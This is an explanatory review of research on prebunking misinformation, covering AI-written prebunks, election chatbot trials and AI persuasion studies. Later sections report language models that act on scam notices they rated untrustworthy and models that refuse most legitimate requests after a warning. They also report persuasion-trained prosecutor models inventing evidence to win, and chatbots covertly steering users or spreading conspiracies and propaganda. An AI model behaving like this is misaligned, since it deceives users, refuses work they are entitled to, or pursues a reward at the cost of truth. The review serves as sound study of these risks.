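Technique-based prebunks work only if manipulation has signs that people can learn to recognise. The philosopher Dan Williams, who reviewed *Foolproof* for Boston Review, objects that true content also plays on emotion and appeals to authority. A truthful report of a massacre is upsetting. A doctor who recommends a vaccine will cite other experts. A journalist who exposes a fraud has to discredit the person responsible, and powerful people do sometimes conspire, as in Watergate. People who learn to distrust these features will distrust some of the most important true stories they read.

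Misleading content can also lack the usual signs of manipulation. Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, give the example of a 2021 *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. The headline implied that the vaccine had killed him. They cite an estimate that misleading headlines of this kind did 46 times as much damage to people's willingness to be vaccinated as claims that fact-checkers had marked false. They treat this as a reason to teach people about manipulation and faulty reasoning instead of relying on fact-checks. But the headline was calm and attacked nobody, so a reader looking for outrage and insults would have found nothing wrong with it.

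Defenders of prebunking reply that the signs are still informative. The Instagram team cites several studies in which misinformation contained more negative emotion than other content. The team accepts that an emotional post isn't necessarily fallacious, but argues that the same facts can always be presented without exploiting people's feelings. On this view, a prebunk makes people aware of an attempt to manipulate their emotions and leaves them to decide what is true. It can also protect them when officials attempt this. The team's example is President Trump and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who stirred up fear about an unproven link between the painkiller Tylenol and autism.

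A sign of misinformation, such as alarming language, is less useful when it is common in true content and when most content is true. Suppose 40% of false items and 20% of true items use alarming language, and 50 of the 1,000 items in a feed are false. The feed will contain 20 alarming false items and 190 alarming true ones. A reader who disbelieved everything alarming would be wrong roughly nine times out of ten, even though false items are twice as likely to be alarming.

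The reply therefore works only if people take alarming language as a cue to check a story rather than as proof that it is false. Pennycook and colleagues' results give little reason to expect them to do this unprompted.

### How quickly the effect fades

Estimates of how long a prebunk's effect lasts range from two days to five months. The fullest evidence comes from *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*. Faunalytics' summary of that work, *Memory Boosters Help Misinformation Inoculation Last Longer*, describes five experiments with 11,759 people in the United States. The researchers compared a text on the scientific consensus about climate change, the *Bad News* game, and a video about emotional manipulation. The text and the video could still have an effect after a month, but the game's effect faded sooner.

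Roozenbeek and colleagues, however, cite a study in which the effect of their emotional manipulation video disappeared within 48 hours. Such differences may arise because many long-term trials also test people immediately after the prebunk, which gives them practice. Someone who sees the video between two other clips and never answers a question about it may forget it much faster.

The five-month figure comes from Instagram, where 66% of the treated group and 44% of the control group answered correctly at the follow-up. Only 244 people from the treated group responded. The researchers do not know whether any of them had also answered the first time, and they acknowledge that more motivated users may have been more likely to reply. The result is therefore weak evidence of how long any one person remembers the video.

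How long a prebunk's effect lasts seems to depend mostly on memory. People who remember a prebunk well tend to stay resistant for longer, and a lesson about one technique is easier to remember than a lesson about six. This may be why the game's effect faded sooner than those of the text and the video. Boosters refresh people's memory of the original lesson and can restore some of its lost effect. Presumably they renew whatever the original prebunk did, so if it mostly made people doubtful, boosters would prolong the doubt.

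Biddlestone and colleagues also recommend boosters based on their survey in 12 countries, but this evidence is weak. Participants who remembered seeing one of the videos before were more confident that they could detect manipulation, yet they were generally worse at it than first-time viewers. The researchers conclude that people need reminders to bring their skills up to their confidence. But these participants had just watched the video again, which should have worked as a reminder. They were also not randomly assigned to have seen it before, so the comparison cannot settle whether boosters help.

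### Why some trials find discernment and others find doubt

The trials differ in how easily people can tell honest items from manipulative ones by tone alone. In the survey in 12 countries, one manipulative post told readers not to trust an economist on inflation because the economist had been fined for reckless driving. The honest counterpart was "Economists explain how recessions occur". Someone who had just learned about personal attacks could tell these apart without knowing any economics. The same lesson is less useful when a true story is as surprising or as hostile as a false one, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found no improvement when the true and false items were comparable.

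Whether a prebunk improves discernment also depends on its subject, even when the same researchers use the same test. In *Tune in to the prebunking network!*, Biddlestone, Roozenbeek and colleagues tested six videos on about 3,200 people and included honest posts in the test. All six made people better at detecting the manipulation or fallacy they covered. Only two improved discernment, one on polarising content and the other on straw man arguments, which attack a distorted version of what an opponent said. A video about "moving the goalposts", which means demanding different evidence whenever someone meets the original demand, seemed to make people distrust honest posts as well. A good result for one prebunk is therefore weak evidence that another will work, even if both are made the same way.

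Discernment may depend most on what people practise. *Bad News* rewards players for producing misinformation and gives them almost no practice in recognising honest news. A later experiment in Seabrooke and colleagues' list tested a remedy with 2,558 participants. Some only played the game, while others also did exercises with feedback on whether they had judged posts correctly. Those who only played showed no gain in discernment, and their doubt rose by 0.35. With the exercises, discernment improved slightly, by 0.06, and doubt rose by only 0.16. In another experiment from the same series, 882 players improved their discernment by 0.19 and became slightly less inclined to call items false. The exercises helped mainly by making people better at recognising real news.

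## How AI systems write and deliver prebunks, and what trials found

A chatbot could give people practice with feedback, which most games and videos leave out. It could show them a claim, ask for a judgement and explain any mistake. The trials so far have tested simpler uses of AI. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial run in the two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election, in which a chatbot followed a fixed script to take voters through two AI-written prebunks about election fraud.

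### How the production line works

The method for writing the prebunks comes from an earlier trial by the same team, *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2024). A language model receives a long prompt, an article that spreads the rumour and a set of official facts, and writes the prebunk. In 2024 the articles came from Breitbart, a right-wing news site, and the facts came from a "Rumor vs. Reality" page run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security. The team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the first trial and GPT-4o for the second.

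The prompt begins with an explanation of why writing a small piece of fake news is safe and useful here. The model must then write a forewarning, a weakened dose of misinformation two or three sentences long, and a refutation. The dose should be emotional and exaggerated, as real misinformation often is, but should avoid names and exact numbers so that the message also covers similar rumours. The refutation should be calm, show how small any real discrepancies are compared with the total vote, and stress that fraud is rare. The prompt therefore sets the conclusion before the model reads the article. This does no harm when the rumour is false, but the process has no step for checking whether it is.

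The researchers developed the prompt using one rumour, that widespread voter fraud had changed election results. The model wrote a draft, people with experience of writing prebunks reviewed it, and the team edited the prompt instead of the draft. They repeated this until a draft needed no changes. They then used the prompt for four more rumours, about voter rolls, hacking, software failures and suspicious shifts in the count after election day.

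The finished article on voter fraud shows the method's strengths and risks. It warns that politically motivated actors spread false claims about elections, then describes Cyber Ninjas, a company that Arizona Republicans hired to recheck 2.1 million ballots in Maricopa County. The company's chief executive said there was no clear record that 74,243 of the postal ballots had been sent out. The article counters this with the company's own recount, which gave Joe Biden 99 more votes and Donald Trump 261 fewer. This answer is specific and effective, although the prompt required the model to leave names and exact numbers out of the dose. The article then wrongly puts these changes at 0.0017% of the county's votes. The correct figure for 360 votes out of 2.1 million is about 0.017%, ten times as much. Both figures are tiny, so the argument still holds, but the error appears in the one article that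 experts had reviewed until they saw nothing left to edit.

The health agency in the vaccine example could use the same process within minutes of hearing the rumour about contamination. It would supply its own test results and a post that spreads the rumour. The prebunk would be only as accurate as those results, and the agency would depend on its official source staying available. The CISA page that the researchers used is no longer online.

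### How the chatbot delivers a prebunk

The chatbot consists of three language-model agents. An input reader classifies each user message into categories such as an answer to the last question, a new question, disagreement, frustration, or an attempt to trick the chatbot into saying something harmful. A state manager tracks the conversation's place in the script and decides whether to ask a follow-up question, repeat the last one or move on. A response writer then writes the reply using that decision, the conversation so far, the prebunking article and the official facts.

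Following the script, the chatbot first offers a refresher on claims of election fraud. It then shares an article, asks for the user's reaction and answers questions, and repeats this with a second article. It ends by asking whether the user's thinking about the claims has changed. Users can skip any question.

This design keeps the main content nearly the same for everyone, which makes a trial easier to interpret. But the wording can vary, and the response writer can also draw on whatever GPT-4o learned in training, so nobody can review its answers to follow-up questions in advance. The script doesn't include exercises like those that helped players of *Bad News*.

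### What the election trials found

In the first trial, in August 2024, 4,293 registered voters read either a prebunk or, in the control group, an AI-written article about remote work. They then read a lightly edited Breitbart article that promoted one of the five rumours, and rated their belief in that rumour from 0 to 10. Average belief rose from 4.89 to 5.32 in the control group and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 in the prebunk group. The prebunk made a difference of about half a point, mostly by keeping the Breitbart article from raising belief. The article on voter rolls raised belief by 1.01 points without a prebunk and by 0.05 with one. The article on late shifts in the count did not raise average belief, and the prebunk against it had no clear effect. At a follow-up later that month, the overall effect was smaller but still statistically significant.

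Linegar and colleagues also report that the unreviewed articles worked as well as the one that experts had helped to refine. However, each article dealt with a different rumour, so the trial cannot separate the effect of expert review from the effect of the topic, which weakens the result as evidence for full automation.

The second trial recruited 5,432 registered voters, of whom 4,385 answered again in the week after the election. About nine in ten were assigned to the chatbot and the rest to a written article. The prebunks covered either claims that non-citizens had voted in Arizona and Nevada or claims about dead and impossibly old people on voter rolls. As an active placebo, the control group chatted or read about making a plan to vote and about laws that stop people with criminal convictions from voting. Everyone then read two short published articles that spread the rumours on their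 assigned topic.

The table gives the difference between the prebunk and control groups. An asterisk marks a statistically significant result.

| Outcome | Immediately | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumour the prebunk covered | −0.320* | −0.200* |
| Belief in a rumour it did not cover | −0.480* | −0.436* |
| Confidence that votes nationwide would be counted accurately | +0.163* | +0.077 |

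The immediate fall in belief in the covered rumour was about 0.3 points, almost the same for Democrats, independents and Republicans. This is reassuring, because Republicans had believed these rumours much more at the start and might have reacted against the message. The gain in confidence had faded by the follow-up, as in the first trial. People tend to trust an election more when their side wins, and after Trump's victory Republicans' confidence rose by roughly a point relative to Democrats', a shift large enough to hide a difference of a sixth of a point.

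### Articles did about as well as chatbots

In a simple version of the researchers' analysis, the article lowered belief in the covered rumour by 0.66 points and the chatbot by about 0.29. The researchers had predicted that the chatbot would work better, since a conversation requires more of people than reading does. The difference between the article and the chatbot falls just short of statistical significance, and only 624 people were in the article group, so it does not prove that articles are better, though it does make a large advantage for the chatbot unlikely, at least on this outcome. The chatbot seemed to raise confidence in the election more than the article did, but that difference could easily be chance.

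One likely reason is that many people did not want to chat. Of those assigned to the chatbot, 31% sent fewer than three messages. When Linegar and colleagues excluded people who had barely engaged with either format, the combined effect rose from 0.320 to 0.463 points. The higher figure may be biased, because people chose whether to engage. Slightly fewer engaged with the prebunking chatbot (67%) than with the placebo chatbot (71%), and those who found the prebunk annoying may have left early.

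This is a reason for the health agency to show every user a short AI-drafted article and make the conversation optional. The agency can also check every word of the article before anyone sees it.

### Why less belief in rumours is not better judgement

The main outcomes of the second trial were belief in false rumours and confidence in elections. None measured belief in true claims, so the trial cannot show whether prebunks also made people more likely to reject them. People who saw a prebunk believed the covered rumour less, believed other rumours less and felt more confident about the count. A prebunk that taught people to dismiss every report of trouble at an election, including accurate ones, would produce the same results.

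The fall in belief in the rumour that the prebunk did not cover has two plausible explanations. Linegar and colleagues see it as a sign of wider resistance, in which learning why one rumour is false helps people reject another. This is believable because the two topics overlap. Someone who learns how officials remove dead people from the voter rolls may also find it harder to believe that thousands of non-citizens are voting unnoticed.

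The other reading is that the prebunks made people more sceptical of any claim about election fraud. The 2024 article on voter fraud, written with the same prompt, encouraged this scepticism. It told readers that such claims return at every election "to scare people" and that they should recognise this as manipulation. A reader who followed that advice would reject a false rumour about another state, but would also be slow to believe a true report of fraud.

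The prebunk did not significantly change people's confidence in the counting of their own ballots or their county's. The researchers take this as evidence that it affected specific beliefs and did not simply make people feel better about elections. But the result does little to show whether people's new doubts were selective, because someone can trust their county as much as before and still dismiss every story of fraud elsewhere.

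The size of the spillover is also odd, since a prebunk should not work better against a rumour it never mentions than against one it covers. The scale may explain this. Two of the paper's regression tables together imply an average starting score of about 9.6 for the uncovered rumour, compared with 4.7 for the covered one. The two should be similar, because people were randomly assigned to topics. Most likely, the score for the uncovered topic is the sum of two ratings, which would run from 0 to 20. In that case, the fall was about 0.24 points per rumour, a little less than the direct effect.

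The 2024 trial also measured belief in true election facts, and that belief rose. This suggests that the prebunk didn't make people doubt everything, but it may have made them readier to side with election officials. If the facts were reassuring ones about how elections work, that bias alone would lead people to accept them and reject the rumours, without judging any claim more carefully.

A better test would include true reports that embarrass officials, such as a county that misprinted its ballots or counted a batch twice. If belief in those reports held steady while belief in the rumours fell, the prebunk would have improved discernment. A test of the health agency's prebunk would need the same kind of item, such as a true report of a vaccine recall. If a trial paired the contamination rumour only with good news about vaccines, users could score well by trusting the agency whether or not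 it was right.

### A briefing tested with true claims

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, did include true claims, although people read a briefing rather than talking to a chatbot. To help produce the content, GPT-4o went through 214,646 claims in 51 languages that professional fact-checkers had examined, and listed the persuasion tactics in each. Two researchers then merged about 28,000 labels into 48 strategies in 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims, and appeals to fear in 30%. Fear, conspiracy theories and fabricated information tended to appear together.

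The briefing was a technique-based prebunk with an unusually broad basis. It explained the 13 groups, how common each was and which ones went together. People then practised on three claims and got feedback. The full version also reminded them that a persuasion strategy shows "how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true". Guo and colleagues call this decoupling, because it separates the style of a claim from its truth.

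In July 2026, the team randomly assigned American adults to one of five groups and analysed the results of 749 of them. Each person rated 7 true and 13 false claims for believability on a scale from 1 to 7. GPT-4o wrote the false claims, and the team compiled the true ones from news outlets and official sources. The last column of the table gives the AUC, where 0.5 means guessing.

| What people read first | Belief in true claims | Belief in false claims | Discernment gap | AUC |
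|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 | 0.76 |
| Decoupling reminder only | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 | 0.76 |
| Prompt to think about accuracy | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 | 0.78 |
| Strategies only | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 | 0.79 |
| Strategies and reminder | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 | 0.80 |

The full briefing widened the discernment gap by 0.23 points, but this change was not statistically significant, with a plausible range from a loss of 0.12 to a gain of 0.58. AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.80, which was just significant after the team excluded three people who had entered through a leaked link, but far from significant with them included. Guo and colleagues call the AUC result unstable.

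The full briefing widened the gap by 0.42 points on topics that people said they knew little about, compared with 0.04 on familiar topics. That makes sense, because people who know the facts have less need to judge a claim by its style. The team had planned this analysis in advance, but the evidence is still weak because the plausible range for the gain starts at 0.03, and people rated their familiarity only after reading the briefing, which could have influenced their answers.

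### Whether the briefing made people cynical

Average belief in true claims was almost identical in all five groups, and a statistical test ruled out a fall of more than about a fifth of the usual spread between people. This is the best evidence here that a prebunk made with AI need not cause general scepticism.

However, the choice of true claims limits what this result proves. They were mostly dry facts about subjects such as the theme of the 2024 World Economic Forum, the length of the boat parade at the Paris Olympics and the change in the US murder rate. People who had just learned to look for fear and outrage would find little of either in them. A true claim that looks manipulative, such as an angry but accurate account of a cover-up, would be a harder test.

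The briefing also gave figures for how often each strategy appears in claims examined by fact-checkers, who rated only 4.3% of them true. It gave none for ordinary, accurate news. Knowing that 65% of dubious claims appeal to authority does not help people spot a false claim if accurate news appeals to authority just as often.

Selective dropout may also have affected Guo and colleagues' results. In the two groups assigned briefings on strategies, 15% of people left before the end, compared with 8% in the other groups, and most of the extra losses came on the briefing pages. Those who stayed may have been more patient, and patient people may judge claims better with or without a briefing. To see how much this could matter, the team recalculated the gain after removing ten people from the comparison group, either the highest scorers or the lowest. The estimates ranged from 0.05 to 0.43 points.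 Dropout alone therefore cannot turn the gain into a loss, but the range again includes zero once sampling error is added.

Many people in the trial dropped out even though they were being paid. Someone who came to a health agency's assistant to ask about opening hours would presumably give up on such a briefing sooner.

### What the decoupling reminder adds

The researchers added the reminder because teaching the strategies alone might lower belief in true claims, but it did not do so among people. Adding the reminder widened the gap from 2.15 to 2.28, a difference that could be chance, and the reminder alone had no useful effect. There may have been no harm for it to prevent because the true claims were so plain.

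It is still worth including. It adds only one or two sentences, and the video that Pennycook and colleagues tested did not improve judgements of truth until they added a prompt. The health agency's assistant might say that some posts about the vaccine will try to frighten people, that a frightening post can still be true, and that people should check the test results.

### Does AI delivery improve discernment?

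AI-written prebunks can lower belief in the specific rumours they refute by about a third to a half of a point on a scale of 0 to 10, and part of that effect lasts for at least a week. They have not been shown to improve discernment. The only trial that measured belief in true claims did not use a chatbot. Its results cannot simply be combined with those of the chatbot trial, because a chatbot that answers follow-up questions can introduce facts, mistakes and emphasis that a fixed briefing does not contain.

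GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are also old models, released in 2024, and current systems are far more capable. A newer model would probably get the Maricopa County figure right and might argue more persuasively, but a more persuasive message could increase either discernment or doubt. To find out which, an agency would have to test its own assistant against a control group and include true claims, some of them unwelcome.

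### Prebunking the assistant itself

An assistant that warns people about rumours can also treat them as true, for example when a user pastes in a false notice and asks for help with it. Several researchers have therefore tried giving prebunks to language models. Guo and colleagues gave their briefings to GPT-4o-mini, prompting it to answer as each of 50 simulated American adults. The claims concerned events after the model's training data ended, so the answers were not in that data.

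The full briefing widened the model's discernment gap from 0.77 to 2.06 points. Teaching the strategies alone widened it to 1.61, and the reminder alone to 1.00. The AUC, which measures how well the model ranks true claims above false ones, rose from 0.68 to 0.82 with the strategies alone and was 0.81 with the reminder added. The reminder seems to have made the model spread its ratings further apart without improving that ranking. Higham and colleagues had warned that the discernment gap can mislead in this way.

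The reminder made a difference with another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. On false claims for which the model reported no factual knowledge, teaching it the strategies alone made it worse at telling true claims from false ones. Its average rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82, its rating of the false ones did not change, and its AUC dropped from 0.68 to 0.60. With the reminder added, the AUC rose to 0.81. The same prebunk can therefore improve one model's judgement but only lower another's ratings, so a developer would have to test it again after every change of model.

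These tests also show that using simulated people to predict how real people will respond can mislead. The full briefing widened the gap by 1.29 points among simulated adults and 0.23 points among real ones. An agency that tested its prebunk only on simulated citizens could expect more than five times the actual benefit.

The same knowledge can also help people spread misinformation. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the list of strategies and told it to write false claims, simulated readers rated them somewhat more believable, at 2.94 on the seven-point scale compared with 2.68. Briefing those readers more than cancelled the increase. The team did not test this on people. It releases the briefing and the prompts only on request.

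*Beyond Belief* compares a wider range of warnings, with less encouraging results. On the model GPT-OSS-20B, a generic instruction to be sceptical worked best, raising the AUC from 0.73 to 0.82. Part of the change was general doubt, because the model's trust in genuine information also fell, from 6.43 to 5.82 out of 7. On LLaMA-3.1-8B, full prebunks with a warning, an example and a refutation backfired, raising the model's trust in supposedly misleading items by about a quarter of a point.

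Both findings are hard to interpret because most of the supposedly misleading items were not misleading. Other models had written them on instruction. Two annotators checked 150 of them and judged 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false. LLaMA may have been right to trust such items more, and GPT-OSS-20B may have scored well partly by doubting true statements.

The same paper includes a sounder test that used 196 deliberately false notices, such as a fake bank notice requesting a one-time security code. Five models rated how credible each notice was, and then a simulated user asked them to act on it. When models had rated a notice as untrustworthy, they still acted on it in 27% to 99% of cases, depending on the model. A 44-word forewarning reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. Longer prebunks with examples and refutations never did better than the forewarning.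 Studies of people usually find that the refutation matters most, but the refutations in this test concerned other notices and gave the model no facts about the one it was handling.

The forewarning also made some models less useful. It cut the share of harmful requests that Gemini 3.6 Flash carried out from 29% to 7%, but it also cut the share of legitimate ones from 89% to 48%. It stopped more legitimate actions than harmful ones. If the health agency's assistant behaved like this, it might refuse to act on a fake clinic notice but also refuse to book a real appointment.

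Training worked better than warnings for one of the two models the researchers trained. They trained LLaMA-3.1-8B to decline to act on 249 false notices and to act on 249 genuine ones. When the model rated each message first, its rate of harmful actions on real scams and false claims from public archives fell from 78% to 27%, while it still carried out 97% of genuine requests. Gemma-2-9B's rate of harmful actions fell further, from 87% to 16%, but its correct handling of genuine requests fell from 98% to 84%. Without the rating step, both models were much easier to fool, and LLaMA's improvement varied widely from one training run to the next.

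## What conversation adds: persuasive force and error

The scripted chatbot in the 2024 election trial lowered belief in rumours no more than a written article did. But chatbots that can argue freely are more persuasive than written messages. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues studied why in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reports three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues.

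Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked with a model instructed to move them towards a set position, and then rated the statement again. The conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, and moved opinion by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no such conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message it wrote, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. A month later, about two-fifths of GPT-4o's effect remained.

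### What makes a model persuasive

In a persuasive conversation, the operator's instructions typically give the model a position to defend. The user states a view and some reasons for it, and the model immediately answers those reasons with facts, or statements that look like facts. It does the same for each new point the user raises. Few people can check any of these claims while they are chatting.

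The number of checkable claims best predicted how persuasive a model would be. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between conditions. Of eight strategies, telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as reframing an issue in terms of the listener's moral values, did worse than that simple instruction.

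Hackenburg and colleagues found that giving models details such as the user's age, party and initial opinion added only 0.43 points to their persuasive effect, though many people fear this kind of tailoring. Other changes increased persuasion more, and several of them also made the models less accurate.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims that were accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
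| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.50 | −12.5 |
| A "reward model" picks each reply (open models) | +2.32 | −2.2 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence | +2.29 | −16 (newer GPT-4o) |
| Ten times more computing power in initial training | +1.59 | Higher, if later training is the same |
| Extra training on persuasive conversations (open models) | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.9 |

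The reward model was a second model, trained on 56,283 conversations, that predicted how much each possible reply would change the user's mind. At every turn the chatbot wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A government or campaign therefore doesn't need the largest models to persuade people.

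### What persuasion costs in accuracy

Across all conversations, 81% of the models' claims were accurate. The team then estimated what would happen if an operator combined the most persuasive settings. The effect would rise from 9.4 points to 15.9. Checkable claims would also rise, from 5.6 per conversation to 22.1, and the inaccurate share would grow from 16% to 30%. An average conversation would go from about one inaccurate claim to between six and seven.

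The persuasion does not seem to depend on the inaccurate claims. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. The errors probably arise because a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of reliable ones. If so, an honest operator could insist on accuracy without losing much persuasive force. But an operator who measured only persuasion would have no reason to notice the errors.

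### The same conversation can build a false belief

In experiments before elections in the United States, Britain and Poland, chatbots also shifted voters' preferences by about 10 percentage points in some cases, according to heise online's *AI chatbots can change political preferences more than election advertising*. Elections are a poor test of whether persuasion favours the truth, because a vote has no correct answer.

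Conspiracy theories make a better test. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A model then argued for or against it. An automated check rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief on a 0–100 scale.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
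|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Unless the model was instructed to be accurate, it was about as good at spreading the theories as at countering them. GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made little difference. GPT-5.2, however, usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

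An instruction to use only accurate arguments cut GPT-4o's ability to promote conspiracies by about two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them almost intact. Part of the drop occurred because the model did not argue for the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. Some persuasive effect remained because a model can mislead with true statements, a practice known as paltering. The health agency's assistant could do the same by truthfully telling users that the manufacturer has supplied millions of safe doses, without mentioning that nobody has tested this particular batch.

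Debunking did have some advantages. It changed belief by 40 points or more in 16% of people in the first experiment, compared with 7% for promotion. It also made people much less willing to post in support of the theory, while promotion did little to make them more willing. And when a model told people that the earlier conversation had misled them, and corrected the false claims in it, they believed the theory less than they had at the start. But the correction came immediately afterwards, which would rarely happen outside an experiment.

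### What happens when an operator rewards belief change

A health agency would naturally judge its assistant by how much it lowers belief in the rumour. If the agency kept testing versions and choosing the one with the largest effect, it would gradually turn an assistant meant to inform people into one built to change their minds.

Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) simulated this process in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*. Small language models played the prosecutor in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court, and tried to persuade another model, the juror, to convict. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so the team could see when the prosecutor made something up. Training rewarded the prosecutor almost entirely for changing the juror's estimate of the chance of conviction.

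With a sceptical juror who began at 10%, the smallest prosecutor's average gain rose from 49 percentage points before training to 86 after it. Its invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six, though nobody had told it to lie. Invented claims were more widespread when the juror was sceptical than when the juror was neutral. This is a bad sign for prebunking, because an agency most wants to persuade the people who distrust it.

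The obvious remedies did not work well. Listing the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the benefit faded as training went on, and the models sometimes broke rules they had just restated in their reasoning. Further training made them almost perfect at spotting invented evidence but hardly reduced their use of dishonest or coercive tactics. Penalizing each use of such a tactic cut the number of uses by more than half, but the models' persuasiveness also improved less. Combining the penalty with training on examples of honest persuasion from a stronger model gave better results.

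The juror was a model, so the experiment does not show how people would respond to these tactics. The prosecutors were also far weaker than current systems. But the problem comes from the reward, which is the same whether the prosecutor persuades with evidence or fabrication. An agency could avoid this by rewarding discernment instead, measured partly on true claims that embarrass the agency.

Users are unlikely to notice if an operator makes the wrong choice. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. With a search engine that placed sponsored books near the top, 22% of people chose one, about what chance would produce. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61% did, and fewer than one in four of these people noticed any bias.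 Telling people about the promotion and labelling the sponsored books lowered the figure only to 56%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may defend their opinions about vaccines more strongly than their choice of novel, but the operator's instructions would be just as hidden from them.

A warning can weaken a chatbot's influence on political opinions. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) told some of their 3,208 participants that operators can prompt chatbots to persuade people and that a chatbot's information may be one-sided. The warning roughly halved the chatbot's effect on participants' opinions without significantly lowering their trust in AI. By contrast, Spearing and colleagues had found that a warning about written articles lowered trust in AI text but did not reduce the article's influence.

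Orchinik and Rand's warning is itself a form of forewarning and, like any other prebunk, might also make people resist accurate corrections. The experiments cannot show whether it does, because they covered contested political issues. An agency that put such a warning on its own assistant might weaken its prebunks.

### When conversation informs people

Chatbots can also leave people better informed. Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, found that about 13% of eligible UK voters had used conversational AI for information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. The team then asked people to research political topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and measured their belief in true and false statements.

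Belief in the true statements rose and belief in the false ones fell, by almost exactly the same amount with either tool. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of the researchers work, reports in a summary that this held even when the chatbot was instructed to be more persuasive. This is compatible with the results on persuasion, since most of what persuasive models told people was accurate, so a conversation could push someone's opinion in one direction and still teach them facts. The participants were also researching a topic, not just responding to a model's attempts to change their minds.

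Other experiments had similar results. Taylor and Richey, in *AI chatbots and political learning*, found that Americans who used ChatGPT to look up crime rates or vaccine safety learned more than people with no help, and about as much as people who used Google. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built a chatbot on California's official voter guide for the November 2024 referendums. Voters who used it answered in-depth questions better than those who used an ordinary digital guide, and were less overconfident. This chatbot is closer to what a health agency needs than one built to debate, because it worked from published official material and people came to it with their own questions.

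The information may matter more than the conversation. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) includes an experiment on the killing of the American activist Charlie Kirk. A debunking dialogue raised trust in the official explanation by 5.1 points compared with a chat about something else. Its advantage over a plain list of information was 2.2 points, which could have been due to chance.

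### How often chatbots repeat false stories

An assistant that tries only to inform people will still make mistakes. In mid-July 2026, the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested six popular chatbots on 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), they asked one neutral question about each story and one that assumed it was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

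The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunk, an answer had to challenge the story at the start, analyse it accurately somewhere in the text and reach the right conclusion, so some of the remaining answers were partly right. Meta AI, for example, wrongly said that a French magazine had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally. It mentioned that it could find no official confirmation, but not until the sixth paragraph.

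The chatbots failed less often than ordinary search results, which counted as failing when every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often than either. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links.

Like many trials of prebunking, the test included no true stories, so it does not measure how often these systems dismiss true reports, which is the more worrying mistake for an assistant meant to give warnings.

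The questions were also all in English. When NewsGuard separately asked chatbots in Mandarin how many Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president, the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek cited Russian state media to support the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Publishing a correction doesn't always stop chatbots from giving false answers. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, found that several models gave misinformation about fake content both before and after Full Fact published articles on the subject.

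### The fake video in Texas

On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video probably made with AI falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day. Researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblower videos. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026), published on 21 October, reports that the man supposedly shown in the video denied being in it.

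By then, some AI systems had spread the story. Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The morning after the video appeared, NewsGuard found that Google's Gemini, Google's AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the accusation. Brandt argues that the chatbots gave the claim "the authority of an answer rather than a post".

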